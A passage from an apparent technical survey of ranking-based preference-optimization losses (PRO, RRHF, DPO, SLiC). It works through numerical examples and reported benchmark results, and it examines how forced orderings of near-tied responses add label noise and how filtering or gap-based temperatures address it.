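$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},\qquad \beta=0.05\,(l-1)^2$$

Here $l$ is the length of the list, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant of the same name in DPO. The SFT weight is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three, 0.45 for four and 0.8 for five. The ranking loss also grows with the list, but more slowly. For a model that assigns all responses equal probability, it rises from 0.69 with two responses to 4.79 with five, a factor of seven, while the SFT weight rises by a factor of 16. Longer lists therefore shift PRO toward imitating the best response.

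In the example, the weighted SFT loss on A adds 9.9 to the total if an implementation sums over tokens and 0.50 if it averages over them.

The SFT term is meant to keep the text fluent. The ranking loss depends only on differences between mean log-probabilities, so it can fall even if every response becomes less probable, as long as the mean log-probabilities of the worse responses drop faster.

### The four-response example

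The full method also divides each score by a temperature that depends on the reward gap, so that close pairs count for less. The calculation below leaves the temperature out.

The quantity $e^{p}$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. It is 0.333 for A, 0.368 for B, 0.273 for C and 0.287 for D. A's share of the total is 0.264, so the loss for picking A is $-\log 0.264=1.33$. With A removed, B's share is 0.397 and the loss is 0.92. With B also removed, C's share is 0.488 and the loss is 0.72. The three losses sum to 2.97.

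RRHF's ranking loss on the same list is 0.15, but the two totals are not comparable. If the model swapped its probabilities for A and B, and also those for C and D, its order would match the ranking and RRHF's loss would be zero. PRO's loss would still be 2.89, because it also depends on how far apart the probabilities are. A model with no preference among the responses would have a PRO loss of 3.18.

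The gradient shows more clearly what training does. At each stage, the loss pushes the response to be picked upward by 1 minus its share, and pushes each of the others downward by its own share. The net push on response $i$ is

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}}{\partial p_i}=1-\sum_{k=1}^{i}q_{k,i},\qquad q_{k,i}=\frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n}e^{p_j}}$$

where $q_{k,i}$ is the share of response $i$ at stage $k$.

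| Response | Picking A | Picking B | Picking C | Net push, PRO | Net push, RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.74 | | | +0.74 | +1 |
| B | −0.29 | +0.60 | | +0.31 | −1 |
| C | −0.22 | −0.29 | +0.51 | 0.00 | +1 |
| D | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.51 | −1.05 | −1 |

RRHF and PRO differ most in how they treat B. RRHF pushes B down. PRO also counts B's comparison with C and D, so on balance it pushes B up, which better suits B's high reward score.

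A reward difference of 0.1 still determines which of A and B gets about twice the push of the other. If their reward scores had been swapped, B would have received a push of 0.71 and A one of 0.36.

Raising A's probability also has a limited effect on the loss, because $e^p$ is an average probability and cannot exceed 1. Even if the model gave every token in A a probability of 1 and the other three responses kept their current probabilities, A's share would be only 0.52, and the loss for picking it would still be 0.66. To lower that loss further, training has to make the other responses, including B, less probable.

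### Why the early stages matter most

Picking A accounts for 45 percent of the loss in the example, and picking C over D accounts for 24 percent. The early stages contribute more because they compare more responses. If the model assigned every response the same probability, the gradient raising the score of the correct pick would have a size of 3/4 in a group of four, 2/3 in a group of three and 1/2 in a pair. The first stage is also the only one that affects the top response's score.

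PRO can push the top response up strongly without separating it much from the runner-up. In the example, it raises A relative to B by 0.42, but C relative to D by 1.05. The first increase is smaller because the stage that picks A spreads the downward push over three responses, and the next stage pushes B back up. In the stage that picks C, D takes all of the downward push. This happens to suit the example, where the near-tie is at the top and the bottom pair has a reward gap of 1.5. If the near-tie were at the bottom, PRO would give it the strongest separation in the list.

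Search-engine researchers, who call this loss ListMLE, met the same problem earlier. In *Position-Aware ListMLE*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues argue that the loss treats all positions as equally important even though it works from the top down. In their example, one scoring function swaps the top two of five documents and another reverses the bottom three. The loss is 3.21 for the swap and 4.72 for the reversal, although the swap is worse by a standard measure of search quality. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the reversal gets three pairs wrong and the swap only one. However, the four-response example shows the same tendency with single pairs. The model's mean log-probability for B is 0.10 too high relative to A, which adds 0.04 to the loss. Its error on C and D is half as large but adds 0.05.

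Lan and colleagues multiply the loss of each stage by a weight that decreases down the list, and report better results than plain ListMLE on search benchmarks. Similar weights might suit a chatbot, which usually shows the user a single response. They would also put more weight on a near-tie at the top.

### Results on the Helpful and Harmless data

Song and colleagues tested PRO in 2023 by training LLaMA-7B on about 161,000 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Yuan and colleagues also used for RRHF. In the basic setting, each list contained only the dataset's two responses. In two other settings, they added a response from Alpaca or ChatGPT and used a reward model to rank all three. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with a different reward model. This was an improvement on the RRHF and SLiC-HF experiments, which each used one model for both ranking and scoring.

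| Method | Two dataset responses | With a third from Alpaca | With a third from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the top response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO has the highest reward in two of the three settings. With a third response from Alpaca, DPO leads by 0.55, so the paper's claim that PRO consistently beats all the trained baselines is not quite right. PRO's most striking result is with a third response from ChatGPT, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRO comes within about half a point of ChatGPT's own score of 68.48.

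Much of the improvement comes from the added text rather than from any ranking loss. Adding a third response from ChatGPT raised plain SFT by 15 points, putting it slightly ahead of RRHF, and raised PRO by 12.6 points.

PRO's lead in the two-response setting comes largely from the harmlessness prompts, where it scored 62.96 to DPO's 54.43. On one of the three sets of helpfulness prompts, DPO scored higher, at 50.13 to PRO's 48.51. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it mostly requires a polite style, while helpful answers require knowledge that a small model lacks.

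Song and colleagues do not give error margins for these scores, and they may not have tuned the baselines equally well. Reinforcement learning beat SFT by only 0.1 in the two-response setting, whereas Yuan and colleagues found PPO roughly level with RRHF on the same dataset. Small differences in the table, such as DPO's lead of 0.55, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

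In the two-response setting, removing the SFT term lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference response, from 21.54 to 9.85, and the reward from 55.35 to 53.25. On the harmlessness prompts, BLEU dropped to 6.94 but the reward rose from 62.96 to 67.20, so the reward model evidently gave high scores to text that had little in common with the reference responses. With three responses per list, removing the term lowered BLEU by less, to 18.29 with Alpaca and 21.84 with ChatGPT, and changed the reward by one point or less.

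### Longer and more varied lists

Song and colleagues then extended the lists from the dataset's two responses to as many as five. They compared four ways of adding responses: from Alpaca alone, from ChatGPT alone, from three models in ascending order of quality (the older OpenAI model Curie, then Alpaca, then ChatGPT), or from the same three models in random order.

Longer lists generally gave higher rewards, but the gain depended on which responses were added. Adding one response from Alpaca helped, but adding more from Alpaca made little difference. Each additional response from ChatGPT raised the reward further.

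Varied responses helped more than similar ones. With four responses per list, adding one from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie's responses score lower on average (48.71 against Alpaca's 52.72). With five responses per list, adding one from each of the three models worked almost as well as adding three from ChatGPT. Song and colleagues attribute this to the bad examples, from which the model learns what to avoid.

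Near-ties are another possible explanation, as they are for SLiC-HF's small gain from longer lists. Two Alpaca responses to the same prompt are likely to be close in quality, so their order carries little information, whereas a Curie response is easier to tell apart from an Alpaca response. This is a guess, because neither experiment measured how close the responses were in quality.

The experiment also raised the SFT weight from 0.05 to 0.8 when it lengthened the list from two responses to five. When the added responses came from ChatGPT, the top response, which the SFT term trains the model to reproduce, usually improved as well. Isolating the effect of length would require holding the SFT weight and the top response fixed. The results do not establish Song and colleagues' suggestion that the model should approach perfect alignment as the list grows without limit, and a longer list cannot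 correct the errors of the reward model that sorts it.

They also tried self-bootstrapping, which adds a response from the model being trained to each list. They split the data into parts and sampled new responses from the latest version of the model before training on each part. In the simplest version, the model overfit the reward model that ranked the lists, much as in the online version of RRHF. They prevented this by never ranking the new response first. Self-bootstrapping then lowered the reward by 1.15 points with the dataset's two responses and by 1.28 with a third from Alpaca, but raised it by 0.39 with a third from ChatGPT. Their explanation is that a model's own samples are useful only if the model is already good.

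### The human evaluation

Three annotators compared responses from the PRO model trained on two-response lists with the responses people had preferred in the dataset. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, each in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first or second position.

| Evaluator | PRO wins | Ties | PRO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22.50% | 56.25% | 21.25% |
| GPT-4 | 55.00% | 4.37% | 40.63% |

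Human judges did not clearly favor either of the two. The results for all four parts of the dataset are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests 20 comparisons for each part and 80 in total. That would make 18 wins, 45 ties and 17 losses, so a single changed verdict could erase the lead. The human figures therefore do not support Song and colleagues' claim that people and GPT-4 both significantly favor PRO. With 80 pairs, even GPT-4's margin could be due to chance.

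Matching the responses that people preferred is still a respectable result for a model of this size. RRHF clearly beat such responses, but Yuan and colleagues started from Alpaca instead of LLaMA and used different annotators, so we can't tell from the two evaluations which method is better. Song and colleagues did not have people compare PRO directly with RRHF or DPO.

The two evaluators differed most on ties. People called more than half of the pairs a tie, while GPT-4 called fewer than one in 20 a tie. If GPT-4 had ranked these pairs for training, it would have put one response above the other in most of the pairs that people called ties.

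### Do pairwise losses miss the global order?

Song and colleagues say that RRHF falls behind on longer lists because pairwise comparisons don't capture "global differences" between the responses. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) similarly says that DPO ignores transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

This is true if training uses only one pair from each list. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* points out that the Plackett-Luce loss carries strictly more information than any single pair. RRHF, however, uses every pair, and a strict ranking of four responses can be reconstructed from its six pairs. The model's own ordering is always transitive because it gives each response a single score. RRHF's loss reaches zero only when no pair is out of order. The Plackett-Luce loss and RRHF's loss therefore both use the order of the whole list, but they differ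 in how much weight they give each part of it.

PRO also doesn't save much computation over comparing every pair of responses. Most of the computation goes into running the language model, which both methods do once per response. Song and colleagues note that PRO needs $n-1$ comparisons instead of $n(n-1)/2$, but comparing the scores takes almost no computation.

In theory, a listwise loss has the advantage of using the data more efficiently. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of training a reward model on rankings. One maximizes the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the full ranking, and the other splits the ranking into all its pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry loss, as the InstructGPT team did. The paper proves that both converge to the correct reward function as the data grow, but the full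 likelihood has lower variance in the limit, so it needs fewer rankings to reach the same precision. Splitting treats the pairs as separate pieces of evidence even though they come from one ranking.

The pairs lead to the same scores because of a property of the Plackett-Luce model. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) traces it to Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the choice between two items does not depend on which other items are present. With the example's reward scores, A ranks above B 52.5 percent of the time whether the list contains two responses or four.

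The proof has conditions that PRO does not meet. It assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Under that model, a near-tie comes out in either order about equally often, so the errors cancel out over many rankings. But a reward model that sorts by score always puts A above B. Zhu and colleagues also could not show an advantage for the full likelihood when data is limited. Their error bound for the full likelihood grows with list length, while the bound for split pairs does not, though they suspect that a tighter analysis would remove the difference.

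Part of the benefit of long rankings may also come from the model's assumptions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) notes that under Plackett-Luce, comparisons of separate pairs in the same ranking are independent. A list with several copies of A and B would therefore give several independent comparisons of the two from one person. The paper calls it improbable that a human evaluator would behave this way.

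PRO's own results suggest that the global order contributes little. With two responses, PRO is a pairwise loss with no wider order to capture, yet it already leads RRHF by 3.10 points. With a third response, the lead is 3.33 points if Alpaca wrote it and 4.85 if ChatGPT did. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the logistic form of the loss, the temperature or the SFT weight. DPO is also a pairwise method, and adding Alpaca's response improved it by 6.5 points, compared with 3.4 for PRO.

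In the most direct test of the claim, an ablation, Song and colleagues removed all but the first stage of the loss, so that the model learned which response was best but not how the other two compared. The reward fell from 58.72 to 58.11 when the third response came from Alpaca, and from 67.97 to 67.75 when it came from ChatGPT. They take this as confirming that the full ranking helps. The drops are small, however, and without the later stages PRO still scores 2.7 and 4.6 points higher than RRHF. The effect could be larger in longer lists, since a list of three leaves only one pair for the later stages to order. But in *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained on lists of eight and found that a Plackett-Luce loss did no better than a logistic loss on all the pairs.

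## How a forced order among near-equal responses becomes noise

The losses described so far use only the order of the responses, except in PRO's temperature. When two responses are almost equally good, their order may depend mostly on chance, but training still moves the model toward that order. How much harm this does depends on how common such pairs are, how often their order is wrong and how strongly the loss enforces it.

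### Where forced orders come from

Many forced orders come from the design of the annotation task. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, note that people who judge the quality of texts usually cannot call a tie. People often call ties when the task allows it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, 31 percent of votes on a set of 14 models were ties, according to Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

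Sorting by reward scores also forces an order, even if two scores differ by far less than the reward model's typical error.

When a judge rounds ratings to whole points, some pairs of responses become exact ties, which RRHF skips, but the gap in other close pairs is exaggerated. For example, responses that deserve 6.6 and 7.4 both receive 7, so a difference of 0.8 disappears. Responses that deserve 7.4 and 7.6 receive 7 and 8, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a full point.

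Small rating gaps are common in widely used data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 response pairs rated by a language model. The two ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the pairs, and by less than half a point in 7,387 pairs. Not all of these are near-ties, because whether a pair is a near-tie also depends on how precise the ratings are.

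### How often a forced order is wrong

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who has to choose between A and B in the four-response example picks B 47.5 percent of the time, although A has the higher reward score. The same person picks D over C 18.2 percent of the time and D over A 4.7 percent of the time. If someone judged all six pairs separately, an average of 1.14 judgments would contradict the reward scores, and 42 percent of those contradictions would come from the near-tie between A and B.

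Extra judgments help much less on close pairs. A single judgment puts A above D 95 percent of the time. Putting C above D that reliably takes a majority vote of five people. For A and B, it takes about 1,100 people, which few annotation budgets allow.

A reward model makes a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues represent its score as the true quality plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\delta$. For two responses whose true quality differs by $g$, the chance of the wrong order is

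$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\delta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the reward model misorders a pair with a gap of 0.1 about 44 percent of the time and a pair with a gap of 1.5 only 1.7 percent of the time. A person who judges the same pair twice may change their mind, whereas a fixed reward model repeats its error every time.

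### Why longer lists hold more near-ties

A list of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If all the responses come from the same source, the share of pairs that are near-ties stays about the same, so the number of near-ties also roughly quadruples. The table assumes that reward scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and counts a pair as a near-tie if its scores differ by less than 0.1.

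| Responses | Pairs | Average number of near-ties | Average gap between neighbors | Average gap between the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 114 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Most near-ties lie in the middle of the list, where the scores are densest. As lists get longer, the gap between the best two responses shrinks more slowly than the gaps in the middle. Longer lists therefore add less noise to the choice of the top response, which RRHF and PRO use as the SFT target, than to the order further down.

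Halving the standard deviation of the scores doubles the share of near-ties, from 5.6 to 11.2 percent. In the PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues found that two responses from the same model had closer scores than responses from different models. Lists sampled from a single model are therefore likely to contain more near-ties than mixed lists of the same length.

### What each loss does with a mislabeled near-tie

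Suppose B is slightly better than A, but the ranking mistakenly puts A first. The model already gives B the higher probability, so the correct label matches the model's order and the mistaken one reverses it. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the higher-ranked response up relative to the other, considering only this pair. The scales differ because RRHF and PRO use mean log-probabilities, while SLiC and DPO use totals.

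| Loss | Push with A ranked first | Push with B ranked first | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 1 | 0 | The two means are equal |
| SLiC, margin 1 | 1 | 0 | The higher-ranked response leads by 1 |
| SLiC, margin 10 | 1 | 1 | The higher-ranked response leads by 10 |
| DPO, first step | 0.5, times $\beta$ | 0.5, times $\beta$ | Never |
| PRO, two responses | 0.525 | 0.475 | Never |

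When a ranking wrongly places the worse of two nearly equal responses first, RRHF stops training on the pair once the model scores them equally, which is nearly right. With a constant margin, training continues until the worse response has a clear lead, and with a logistic loss it never stops widening that lead. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) similarly criticize DPO for turning the error directly into a gradient on the policy when a label is reversed or the pair has no clear winner.

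The Plackett-Luce loss on the full list is just as sensitive to the label. Although A and B barely differ in quality, ranking B first almost exactly swaps the pushes they receive, while the pushes on C and D change by only about 0.01. Under either ranking, though, the loss pushes both A and B up.

The losses also differ in how they combine conflicting labels. Suppose that the data contain many near-ties like this one, which the model cannot tell apart, and that a share $q$ of the labels favors A. Let $d$ be A's lead over B in whatever score the loss uses. The average losses are then

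$$\begin{aligned}
\text{RRHF:}\quad & q\max(0,-d)+(1-q)\max(0,d)\\
\text{SLiC:}\quad & q\max(0,\delta-d)+(1-q)\max(0,\delta+d)\\
\text{Logistic:}\quad & -q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)
\end{aligned}$$

RRHF's average loss is lowest at $d=0$ whenever any labels conflict. SLiC's is lowest at $d=\delta$, where $\delta$ is its margin, when more than half of the labels favor A. The logistic loss is lowest at $d=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which under Bradley-Terry equals the difference in reward scores.

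| Share of labels for A | True gap | Best lead, RRHF | Best lead, SLiC with margin 1 | Best lead, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 81.8% | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 95.3% | 3.0 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 100% | Unknown | 0 or more | 1 or more | No limit |

SLiC thus produces the same lead from a 52.5 percent majority as from a 95.3 percent majority. With RRHF, the majority has no effect in either case. Only the logistic loss recovers the size of the gap, and only if the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

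Sorting by reward scores removes that variation. If the reward model consistently ranks responses like A above responses like B, the last row applies, and the logistic loss keeps widening the lead. The hinge losses are then safer because they eventually stop widening it. In practice, the SFT term, the other pairs and the end of training also limit how far the model moves.

### How reliably people tell responses apart

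A tie threshold should reflect how much a scorer's judgments vary when quality stays the same. The PRISM dataset allows a rare direct measurement of this variation. Its 1,500 participants talked with 21 language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

In 44 cases, the same person rated identical responses to the same prompt, usually because two related models had produced the same text. The two ratings differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8, and by no more than 6.25 points in three-quarters of the cases. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend treating responses as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold of 5 to 10 points. With a threshold of 5, 20 percent of the comparisons in PRISM are ties. Changing the threshold barely moved the best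 and worst models in the ranking but reordered those in the middle.

This estimate rests on few cases, and in most of them the person saw identical texts at the same time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for larger inconsistencies in the same dataset. Of the 683 pairs they found in which one person had rated nearly identical material, 136 (20 percent) had scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

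Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response and model, with an average difference of 35 points. Kirk and colleagues report a lower average of 5.8 because they counted every duplicate they found, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases with large differences. A threshold of 5 to 10 points would not catch the larger inconsistencies.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference. All the inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, fell into this group. In another 14 cases, several standards could reasonably apply, and the person may have used a different one each time. For example, one participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. A forced comparison would hide the difference between the two groups, since both would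 produce a winner.

Raters disagree with each other much more than they disagree with themselves. In the 40 cases where several PRISM participants rated the same response to the same prompt, their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. If a different person scored each response in a list, the order may depend more on the raters than on the responses.

Gao and colleagues collected figures published up to 2024 on how often a label disagrees with a trusted reference, such as an expert's choice. Crowd workers disagreed with the reference in 19 to 37 percent of pairs on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Language models acting as judges disagreed in 15 to about 41 percent of pairs across five datasets, and reward models in 21 to 37 percent across four. The newest judges may do better, but the rates depend on how close the responses are, so a figure from one dataset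 may not hold for another.

### What noisy labels do to training

Gao and colleagues then measured how such errors affect the trained model on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests for help. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. A smaller model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired these responses at random. They added errors to the labels, trained the smaller model with DPO and counted how often the reward model scored its outputs higher than those of the SFT model.

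Three kinds of noise produced the errors. Random noise flipped every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise followed the Bradley-Terry model, with a temperature that controlled the error rate. Gaussian noise added a random error to each reward score. Stochastic and Gaussian noise mainly affect close pairs.

When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45 percent of the labels wrong, the trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time. At 50 percent, when the labels carried no information, it did worse than the SFT model.

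The type of noise made no significant difference at a given error rate. This is surprising, because confusing two nearly equal responses should do less harm than preferring a bad response to a good one. But the experiment is not a clean test. To reach a 20 percent error rate on the summaries, Gao and colleagues set the temperature of the stochastic noise to 0.9, which flips a pair with a gap of 3.0 only about 3 percent of the time. To reach 45 percent, they raised it to 8.0, which flips the same pair about 41 percent of the time. Stochastic noise therefore affects almost all pairs at high error rates and resembles random noise. At low error rates, it mostly affects close pairs, but no type of noise does much damage at those rates, so a difference would be hard to detect.

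Gao and colleagues studied errors in separate pairs, whereas *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* allows for errors in the ranking of a whole list.

### Filtering out close pairs

The simplest remedy is to leave close pairs out of the training data. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs for which the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the reward scores, was sufficiently confident of the winner. A confidence threshold $t$ is equivalent to a minimum gap:

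$$\sigma(r_w-r_l)>t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_w-r_l>\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.8 requires a gap of 1.39. In the four-response example, it removes only the A-B pair, though the B-C pair barely passes with a gap of 1.4. A threshold of 0.9 requires a gap of 2.20 and leaves only the A-D and B-D pairs. A threshold of 0.99 removes all six pairs.

A threshold of 0.8 improved the results with stochastic and Gaussian noise at every error rate on both tasks, even though it removed more than half of the pairs. It did not help against random noise, which affects clear and close pairs equally. A threshold of 0.99 made the results worse because too little data remained.

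These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect, because the filter used the same reward model that defined the ground truth and graded the results, which gave it the true gap in every pair. An ordinary reward model only estimates the gap, and its largest errors can make a near-tie look like a clear win.

More recent studies also find that DPO learns less from close pairs. Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 pairs from each. The model did best with the widest gaps and worst with the narrowest. The amount of data cannot explain this difference, but the quality of the responses might, since a pair with a wide gap is more likely to contain a very good response. The result therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from wrong labels.

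*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared more ways of choosing pairs, using 200 scored responses per prompt. Pairs with small score gaps gave poor results, but no choice of pairs left the model worse than it had been after SFT. The best pair was usually a response scoring about two standard deviations above the average and one scoring about two below it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this beat the usual pairing of the highest and lowest scores by about 3 percentage points. One possible reason is that the highest of 200 scores often belongs to a response that the reward model scores too high.

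A filter also changes the amount and kind of data that remains. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum rating gap from one point to five. As the gap rose, the number of pairs dropped from 148,764 to 1,815, and a growing share of the preferred responses came from a stronger teacher model. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effects of these changes, and it did not include a run without a filter.

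### When a close pair is still informative

When two very similar responses differ in one important detail, such as a single wrong step in a calculation, their order is informative even though the gap is small. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) deliberately uses such pairs. Its second training phase favors pairs with a gap below 0.15, mostly an original solution and a refined version that uses the same strategy, to teach the model small improvements in individual reasoning steps. The order of these pairs is more trustworthy than that of two random samples because the researchers know how the two versions differ.

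Pang and colleagues found another use for close pairs. They trained with DPO on the pairs with wider gaps, then applied SFT to the preferred responses in the close pairs, which gave better results than discarding those pairs. SFT does not train the model against the other response, so if the label is wrong, the model only learns to imitate the second-best of two nearly equal responses. SFT also avoids a problem that Pang and colleagues associate with close pairs, in which DPO makes both responses less probable. Similar responses share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other.

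Some of the disagreement about close pairs comes from different definitions of the gap. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends selecting pairs with a small gap, on the grounds that they produce stronger gradients and carry more information. But it computes the gap from the model's own probabilities relative to a reference model. A small gap of this kind means the model does not yet distinguish the two responses, though the scorer may give them clearly different scores.

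The four-response example contains both kinds of pair. The model's mean log-probabilities for C and D differ by only 0.05 and are in the wrong order, but the reward scores differ by 1.5, so the model can learn from this pair. For A and B, the mean log-probabilities and the reward scores each differ by only 0.1. A filter based on the log-probability gap would treat the two pairs alike, whereas one based on the reward gap would keep C and D and drop A and B.

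*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also uses language models to judge how difficult examples are, but recommends the opposite. It removes the examples that reference models find hardest to learn, and reports that this predicts preferences more accurately than training with DPO on all the data. Difficulty rankings from a 3-billion-parameter model worked less well for training a 7-billion-parameter model, so an example that is too hard for one model may still be useful for another.

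No single cut-off is likely to suit every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that close pairs with reliable rankings are informative, and that its best margin setting depends on the spread of the gaps. A setting that worked on one dataset led to repetitive text on another.

### Do the errors cancel out?

A forced order on one near-tie matters little if similar pairs elsewhere in the data have the opposite order. Random errors across many prompts should partly cancel, leaving the model with a slight preference in the right direction. Gao and colleagues found that DPO still improved the model when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, which supports this argument. The size of the remaining preference also depends on the loss. It is small with a logistic loss, but SLiC's loss turns even a slight majority into a gap as large as its margin.

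Labeling errors cancel out only with a lot of data. Among $N$ independent near-ties with a gap of 0.1, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 5 percent of $N$ on average, but this difference varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ by chance. With 100 near-ties, the expected surplus is 5 and the typical variation is 10, so wrong labels could easily outnumber correct ones. With 10,000, the expected surplus is 500 and the typical variation is 100. The near-ties also have to be similar enough for the model to learn the same thing from them. Even labels that cancel perfectly can still do harm, as the drop in performance with completely random labels shows.

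Training for several epochs, or passes through the data, repeats the same forced orders without adding new labels, so a model with enough capacity can start to memorize them. Yuan and colleagues trained RRHF for three epochs, and Song and colleagues trained PRO for two.

Errors also fail to cancel if most of them are in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, but they leave open whether removing highly inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. The scale may explain part of the difference in ratings,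 since someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Length is a likely source of bias in comparisons of responses. In PRISM, each additional 100 characters was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher, after accounting for several features of formatting and wording. At that rate, a difference of 185 characters corresponds to about 5 points, enough to break a tie at the lowest recommended threshold. This doesn't prove bias, because longer responses may be better. But if a scorer favors length, it will affect the ranking most when the responses are close in quality.

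Suppose B is longer than A, and the people comparing them score it 0.3 higher for its length. A then wins 45.0 percent of the time instead of 52.5 percent, so the majority now favors the wrong response. If D had the same advantage over A, A would still win 93.7 percent of the time, down from 95.3 percent. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) simulates the opposite bias by flipping labels so that shorter responses win more often. In either case, the model learns a preference about length from the near-ties, and more labels from the same source strengthen that preference.

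## Weighting comparisons by the size of the quality gap

Discarding close pairs requires a cut-off, so a pair just below it is ignored while a pair just above it counts in full. A developer can instead keep every pair and use the reward gap to set how strongly the loss separates the two responses. PRO does this with a temperature, LiPO with a weight on each pair, and other methods with a margin.

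### PRO's temperature

The basic PRO loss treats all lower-ranked responses alike, whether they are slightly or much worse than the response at the top. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* argues that a slightly worse response should get a light penalty and a much worse one a heavy penalty. It therefore divides each score by a temperature:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k/T_k^k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{p_i/T_k^i}},\qquad T_k^{i}=\frac{1}{r_k-r_i}\ \text{ for } i>k,\qquad T_k^k=\min_{i>k}T_k^i$$

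As before, $p_i$ is the mean log-probability of the response ranked $i$-th, $r_i$ is its reward score, and $k$ is the stage. The temperature of a lower response is the inverse of its reward gap to the current top response, so dividing $p_i$ by the temperature multiplies it by the gap. The top response takes the smallest temperature in the stage, which multiplies its log-probability by the largest gap.

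With only two responses, both have the same temperature, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\big((r_1-r_2)(p_1-p_2)\big)$$

The temperature thus multiplies the difference in scores by the reward gap. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes up the better response's score relative to the worse one's for three pairs from the four-response example, with each pair treated as a list of two.

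| Pair | Reward gap | Push without temperature | Push with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| C, D | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| A, D | 3.0 | 0.46 | 1.17 |

Without the temperature, the near-tie gets the strongest push, because the model has that pair furthest out of order. Adding the temperature makes its push about 15 times weaker than the push on C and D.

The weaker push on a near-tie also fades more slowly as the better response's lead grows. The quality gap multiplies the lead inside the logistic function, so a pair with a large gap soon reaches the flat part of the curve, while a near-tie stays on the slope. Once the better response in each pair leads by more than about 1.4, A and B get a stronger push than A and D. At that lead, the better response's tokens are, on average, about four times as probable as the worse one's.

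The formula is undefined for an exact tie, because the temperature would be 1 divided by 0. An implementation can avoid this by multiplying by the gap instead of dividing by its inverse. The loss for two tied responses is then always $\log 2$, so its gradient is zero.

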